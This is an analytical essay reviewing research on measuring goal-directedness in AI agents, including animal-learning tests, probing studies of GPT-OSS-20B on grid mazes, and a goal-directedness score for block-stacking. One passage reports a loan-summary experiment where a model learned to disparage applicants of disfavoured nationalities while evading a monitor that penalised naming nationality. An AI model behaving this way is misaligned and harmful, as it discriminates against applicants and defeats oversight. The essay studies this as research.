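In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Their best argument is about how finely we describe goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat or only something yellow. Each description can fit its behaviour, and we can always add another condition. MacDermott and colleagues illustrated this problem by computing the best policies for a small grid with one to four goal squares in a row. As the goal got larger, the policies scored as less directed towards the true reward, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of deliberate aim. But when the researchers searched for any utility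 function that fit, the score stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. It therefore looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by probing. Different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when the mouse searches for something yellow without representing it as cheese. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned.

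This experiment is weak evidence about goals. Sorting points into two groups is a task, but it doesn't involve pursuing an outcome over time. The probes also took raw weights as input instead of activations. A failed probe may mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form, as happened with the colour labels in Othello.

The argument about descriptions is harder to answer, but it applies to people too. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere in the house. We can still predict that they will look for it at home and not at the office. A goal attribution can also leave some details undetermined and still be true or false about the differences that matter. Moving the cheese away from everything yellow would settle one of the questions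 about the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents, where each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

### Two unknowns in a language model

We can usually guess what an animal wants. Smith and colleagues suggest that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses in most situations, and once the desire is more or less fixed, we can infer something about the animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain its actions, even before we consider that several rewards can explain the same policy. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to "reduce training loss", an obvious candidate,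 to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness.

The beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. A sentence in the prompt can change them, or can lead the model to play a character who believes something else, and the output may look the same in either case. In ordinary conversation, talking is also nearly all a model does. When a person says one thing and acts as if another were true, we usually trust the action more, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two pieces of text, and neither is clearly the better guide to its beliefs. For this reason, Smith and colleagues expect agents that use tools or write code to provide better evidence. A good probe could also identify the beliefs, leaving only the desires unknown.

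### Two tests from animal learning

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson faced much the same problem with animals in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They proposed that an act is goal-directed if it meets two conditions, each with its own test. The act must depend on a belief that it causes an outcome, and on a desire for that outcome.

To test whether an animal acts because it believes the act produces an outcome, experimenters break the link between the two. For example, after rats have learned to press a lever for food, experimenters may give them food just as often when they don't press. If a rat presses because it believes pressing produces food, it should now press less. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks faced a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. The chicks kept running towards it. They didn't adjust their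 behaviour to its consequences, even though running towards food looks like a clear case of pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite later work by Heyes and Dickinson for the view that only controlled laboratory experiments can establish such intentions.

To test the desire, experimenters make the outcome less attractive, which is called devaluation. Rats first learn to press the lever for food. Away from the lever, they eat the same food and then receive an injection that makes them ill, so they come to dislike the food. They then return to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If it did, they could simply learn that pressing leads to something unpleasant. Because no food comes, a rat can press less only by combining what it knows about the lever with how it now values the food. Rats with moderate training do press less, while rats with much more training often press as before, apparently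 out of habit.

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later found that a rat that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry often kept pressing when it was full, unless it had previously eaten that food while full. It seems that an animal has to learn the value of an outcome separately from how to get it.

A state model passes neither test by itself. A probe can perfectly read the position of the robot described earlier, which follows a fixed table from positions to movements. If an engineer reverses the wheels, so that the command for "left" moves the robot right, the robot still represents its position correctly but issues the same commands as before. If the dock stops supplying power, the robot keeps returning to it. A robot that plans with an up-to-date dynamics model would change its commands when the wheels were reversed. If its goal were to get electricity, it would also look for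 another dock when the first stopped working. The position probe could score equally well on both robots. A dynamics model isn't enough either, since a robot might correctly predict that "left" now moves it right but not use that prediction when choosing its movements.

### The same tests on a trained network

If a network's weights are fixed and nothing in its input indicates that an action now has a different effect, it will act on the old dynamics even if it is a good planner. With language models, experimenters can describe the change in the prompt.

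Smith and colleagues discuss a case that would suit both tests. Researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might do this to influence the second copy, or it might have a reflex to write harsher summaries for those groups.

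One could test the belief by telling the model that the second copy will read only the original application. A slanted summary would then have no effect, so a model that slants it to influence the second copy should stop. One could test the desire by telling the model that favouring these nationalities no longer earns a reward. If the slant remains in both cases, a reflex becomes the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues describe a similar check for a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't trying to change what the owner believes.

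The closest existing experiment to devaluation in a language model agent is probably in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent still picked up a key in 17% of runs after the researchers had removed the door the key opened. The paper doesn't present this as a devaluation test, and unlike in the rat experiments, the agent could see from the start that there was no door. Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran a related experiment on a network trained by reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent had learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. This separates two outcomes that training had always combined, though it isn't devaluation either.

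Researchers can also apply both tests inside a network. For the first, they would edit the predicted result of an action and see whether the network chooses differently. The Sokoban edits come close to this, because marking a route as unused made the agent take another one. For the second, they would edit the value of an outcome and leave the world model alone. In the corridor example, they would change the stored number for the rewarded cell from 1 to 5. The agent should turn round, while a probe for its position should still decode the same cell as before. Baldwin tried similar edits to the corner preference in an Othello network, with only partial success.

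A probe for the world model could help explain why a language model in these tests keeps slanting its summaries after the prompt has changed. The model may be doing so by reflex, or it may not have taken in the new information. To help tell which, the probe must read what the model represents about the new arrangement, not just detect the words in the prompt. If the slanting stops, the model may only have treated the new information as an instruction to stop. A probe can't rule that out, so experimenters would need to describe the change without hinting at how the model should respond.

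## What is learned by probing an agent's beliefs alongside its actions?

When an agent makes a bad move, it may be wrong about its surroundings, or it may not be pursuing the goal. Behaviour alone often can't show which explanation is right, but probing the agent's beliefs might. Two studies from 2026 try this on a language model that navigates small grids. They find that the model's activations contain rough information about the locations of the agent and its destination. They provide much weaker evidence that errors in these beliefs explain the agent's mistakes.

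### Reading a map from the agent's activations

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026), Raghu Arghal and colleagues have GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one token per cell: "#" for a wall, "A" for the agent and "G" for the goal. The model answers with up, down, left or right, then receives a new prompt with the updated grid.

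The researchers first hid the cells that the agent hadn't seen yet, but the model kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. The researchers therefore showed the agent the whole grid, which makes its mistakes easier to interpret but means it never has to infer anything hidden.

The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from empty rooms to mazes without loops. On average, 100% of the agent's moves were optimal in empty rooms and 66.6% were optimal in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent's success seems to depend on the route's difficulty rather than its direction.

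To find out how the agent represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's row and column to classify the cell as open, wall, agent, goal or outside the grid. Applying the probe to every cell produces what they call a cognitive map.

A nonlinear probe got 69% to 75% of cells right, depending on grid size, and a linear probe got 20% to 39%. (The paper's text gives 39% for 11×11 grids, but its chart shows 39% for 15×15 grids and 32% for 11×11.) Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

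The linear probe's failure doesn't support this conclusion, because of how the probe received the coordinates. Its score for label $c$ at row $x$ and column $y$ is

$$\ell_c=u_c\cdot h+a_cx+b_cy+k_c,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and the other letters, apart from $x$ and $y$, are learned weights. For a given grid, $u_c\cdot h$ is the same for every cell. The probe can therefore only cut the grid along straight lines into at most five patches, one for each label. It could never draw scattered walls, however the model stored them. The Othello researchers avoided this problem by learning separate weights for each square, and the same method would be a fair test here.

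The nonlinear probe's overall accuracy is almost no evidence that the model has a map. The example grids in the prompts have a wall all the way round, which takes up 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 grid. A standard maze of that size has 17 open cells inside this ring. A rule that labelled the ring "wall" and everything inside it "open" would get the agent's and goal's cells wrong, but it would still be right on 39 of the 49 cells (80%) in the maze and 47 (96%) in an empty room. The probe receives the coordinates and so could learn this rule, but it was right on only 72%, partly because it labels too many cells as the agent or the goal.

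The positions of the agent and the goal are much better evidence. The cell that the probe ranks as most likely to contain the agent is correct in 83% of 7×7 grids and 40% of 15×15 grids. For the goal, the figures are 80% and 20%. A random guess among the open cells of a 15×15 grid would be right about 1% of the time. The misses are usually close, one or two steps away on average. But the probe's map is blurred, and in the largest grids it labels about twelve cells as the goal.

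The model carries rough information about both positions to the end of the prompt, but the probe can recover much less of it after the model has reasoned. On 11×11 grids, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of agent positions it labelled correctly fell from 85% to 55%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that, by then, the activations are mostly used to choose the next move.

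### Do errors in the map explain the agent's mistakes?

The researchers then placed the agent and the goal in their most likely cells on each decoded map, worked out the best moves, and compared those moves with what the agent did. The table gives percentages, and the bottom row averages the five sizes.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on decoded map |
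|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9×9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11×11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13×13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15×15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Average | 86.9 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

More than half of the agent's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

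But the agent's moves fit the true grid better than the decoded map at every size. We would expect the opposite if the agent were acting on the decoded map. According to an appendix, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid at 7×7, and 61.1% were at 15×15. Together with the table, this means that about 8.6% of all moves on the smallest grids were right only on the true grid, and about 1.3% were right only on the decoded map. On the largest grids, the shares were about 13% each. So when a move was right on only one of the two, the agent mostly followed the true grid on the smallest grids and showed no clear preference on the largest.

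The simplest explanation is that the model has better information than the probe recovers. The model can look back at the grid in the prompt while it reasons, but the probe reads only three tokens. Arghal and colleagues also point out that reducing a blurred map to one cell for the agent and one for the goal discards the map's uncertainty. Their conference poster therefore allows the three, five or ten most likely positions, and the decoded maps then account for more of the moves. If a move counts as explained when it is optimal for any of these positions, that share cannot fall as more positions are allowed. The paper calls a similar test "rather loose".

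A second problem is that almost any wrong map would make some mistakes look optimal. Suppose the goal is three cells to the agent's right, behind a wall, and the agent has to go up and around. Moving right is then a mistake, but it is optimal on any map that lacks that piece of wall. The probe misses between 17% and 33% of wall cells, so its map could easily make this move look optimal even if the model had represented the wall correctly and chosen badly for some other reason.

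A mistaken move can also be optimal on the decoded map by chance. In an open room, two of the four moves are optimal unless the goal is in the agent's own row or column, so nearly half of all moves would be optimal even on a map that placed the agent and goal at random. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal at each position. The share of mistakes that are optimal on the decoded maps follows the same trend, falling from 88.4% in the most open grids where the agent made mistakes to 37.4% in mazes.

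A good baseline would randomly alter the true grid, removing as many walls as the probe misses and shifting the agent and goal by distances similar to the probe's errors. We could then count how many of the agent's mistakes would be correct actions in the altered grid. Neither the paper nor its appendices include such a baseline. Without one, we can't tell from the 57.9% how many mistakes came from the agent's beliefs.

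### Predicting the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans. They trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations of three tokens, taken either just before or just after the model reasoned. The small transformer had to predict all ten moves at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route by extending its own earlier predictions.

| Moves predicted correctly from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
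|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| First 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that the activations hold a longer plan before reasoning, and that reasoning shifts the emphasis to the next move. But where this shift appears depends on the decoder. A decoder with two layers instead of four correctly predicted the first move 66% of the time from the activations after reasoning, and those activations remained better than the earlier ones for predicting up to four moves.

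Random guessing is also too low a baseline for detecting a plan, because agents often keep moving in the same direction. Suppose this agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time. A decoder that gets the first move right 40% of the time and predicts the same move for the next three steps would get all four right about $0.4\times0.7^3\approx14\%$ of the time, close to the 13% in the table. The real repeat rate would be easy to measure, and a decoder should have to beat the baseline calculated from it before we credit the model with a plan. The agent's prompt at each step also contains only the instructions and the current grid, so any plan it forms at the first step is lost unless it forms the same plan again.

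### Copying activations, and a goal stated in the prompt

To test whether these representations affect the agent's behaviour, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They ran the model on one grid and copied in activations from the other, at the tokens for the whole grid, at the changed cells only, or at the tokens just before or after reasoning. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, but copying all layers at once always did.

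The failures are weak evidence against the map, because editing one layer may not be enough, as the Othello edits showed. The successes aren't evidence for the map either, because copying every layer replaces nearly everything the model has computed at those tokens, including much that has nothing to do with the map. A more convincing test would be to move only the decoded goal and see whether the agent walks to the new place. Until someone does this, we don't know whether the map affects what the agent does.

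Even a causal map would not have revealed the agent's goal, because the prompt supplies it by instructing the model to reach "G" in as few steps as possible. The probe's "goal" label marks the cell containing the letter "G", and it would presumably mark the same cell if the prompt instructed the agent to avoid it. The study therefore measures how well the model carries out an instruction and doesn't identify any goals of the model's own.

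The experiments with keys come closest to showing a preference that the instructions didn't ask for. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is so common in games. The prompt for these tests may be a simpler explanation, since in it the researchers explain how keys work and warn that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

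In another layout, two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key 67% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often it took the same route when the key was absent, so we can't tell how much the key attracted the agent.

### Splitting a bad move into two parts

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) is a follow-up by a partly overlapping team. It studies 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B on a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door. It uses probes to estimate a probability for every state the agent might believe it is in, rather than choosing the single likeliest position. A state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

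Let $q(s)$ be the decoded probability of state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the value to the agent of the state that action $a$ leads to. The regret $\Delta$ of the agent's actual move $a_t$ is how much value it loses, on average over $q$, compared with an agent that always knows the true state. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\max_a\mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a_t)]}_{R}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_aQ(s,a)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a)]}_{I}.$$

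$R$ is the belief–action gap, the value the agent loses by not making the best move given its beliefs. $I$ is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent would gain by learning the true state before it moved.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to being in a state where "up" is right and 0.4 to being in one where "down" is right. The right move is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The agent can expect 0.6 from going up and 0.4 from going down, while an agent that knew the state would get 1. If it goes down, its regret is therefore $1-0.4=0.6$. Of this, $0.6-0.4=0.2$ comes from acting against its own belief ($R$), and $1-0.6=0.4$ comes from not knowing the state ($I$). Only $R$ counts against its goal-directedness.

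The calculation also needs a value for each state, which Okcu and colleagues infer from the agent's moves with a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. They model each state's value as a weighted sum of the average activations in that state, and choose the weights that make the observed moves most probable. For the "before" condition, they force the model to answer without reasoning.

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
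|---|---|---|
| Regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

With reasoning, the belief–action gap fell by more than 40%, while the decoded belief became less certain. Okcu and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. On moves from states that weren't in the probes' training data, the gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, but total regret hardly changed (0.700 to 0.670).

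The split is useful, but a less certain belief can lower $R$ by itself. In the example, going down with a decoded belief of 0.6 and 0.4 gives an $R$ of 0.2 and an $I$ of 0.4. If the decoded belief had been 0.9 and 0.1, the same move would have given an $R$ of 0.8 and an $I$ of 0.1. On unseen states, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, so some of the fall in $R$ may come from the probes and not from the agent.

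The inferred values are another weak point. They predict only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. If the agent's state is certain, $R$ is zero exactly when the agent makes the move that the values rank highest. So values that predict the moves better tend to give a smaller gap, even if the agent is no more consistent. The team also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a unit of value may not mean the same thing in both columns. They repeated the analysis with different settings for how strongly values determine moves, and the gap fell each time, but this doesn't address either problem. Calculating $R$ from the true state with a single set of values for both conditions would help.

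In a separate layout with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues trained the same kind of value model on the moves of an optimal planner. Its accuracy was 96.0% on the planner's moves, compared with 45.4% on the agent's. They conclude that the activations reflect the best moves more clearly than the agent's behaviour does. However, as in the corridor example, a model trained on the optimal moves can learn which squares are nearer any destination if the activations encode position well enough.

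### Cases where the model had the right information

The clearest examples of a gap between belief and action are three failures in which the agent chose to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same grid in a separate query, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These examples don't depend on inferred values, and they show that the model could read the relevant part of the grid. Three selected cases can't show how common this gap is, though, and the question may have led the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose.

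Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. On a smaller set of decisions, they asked the model at each point whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases did any answer also switch between right and wrong.

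So the model rarely changes its preferred move because it has corrected a mistake about its immediate surroundings. It might instead have corrected a mistake about where a route leads, which none of the six questions covered. The questions test a state model, but many bad moves in a maze probably come from failing to work out what happens several steps later.

Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the agent's choice. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given the move it originally made a probability below 0.7, it switched to the second choice every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. This is strong evidence that the model uses its written reasoning, but the added sentence names the answer, so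 the effect may be closer to following a suggestion than to revising a belief.

Edits to activations did much less. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at up to 12 of the latest reasoning tokens, at the best single layer tested, produced the intended move in 20.8%. Okcu and colleagues chose this location because a probe there could predict how decided the model was. How decided a model is doesn't determine which move it favours, so it isn't very surprising that edits there gave little control over the move. They acknowledge that the model may still use the information in ways these edits couldn't change.

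### Measuring pursuit without probes

We can also try to separate ability from pursuit without examining activations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result given its abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

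In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it helps to measure several times. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers give it a separate task where it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

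With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair is 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but its actual towers average 16.35 cm. Its goal-directedness is then $(16.35-15)/(16.8-15)=0.75$. A less capable model whose best possible average is 16.35 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, all now several generations old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were only a step in a larger task. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped a little, but not enough to close the gap. The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, and it roughly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling.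 This suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about a model, at least in block-stacking tasks.

Like the separate tasks that Everitt and colleagues use, the decoded beliefs in the grid studies help researchers avoid blaming an agent for what it can't do. The separate tasks are easier to trust because they measure an ability directly, without a probe that could add information of its own. But they need a goal that divides neatly into parts, and they assume that the model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. They also can't show what the model believed when it made a particular mistake. Researchers could run a similar test on the grid agent by asking it to locate the walls, the goal and itself, then calculating how well it would navigate if it used those answers. Okcu and colleagues already did part of this by asking about the walls.

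Everitt and colleagues' score also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops after one measurement may be weakly pursuing the tall tower or strongly pursuing a quick answer, and the score is low in both cases.
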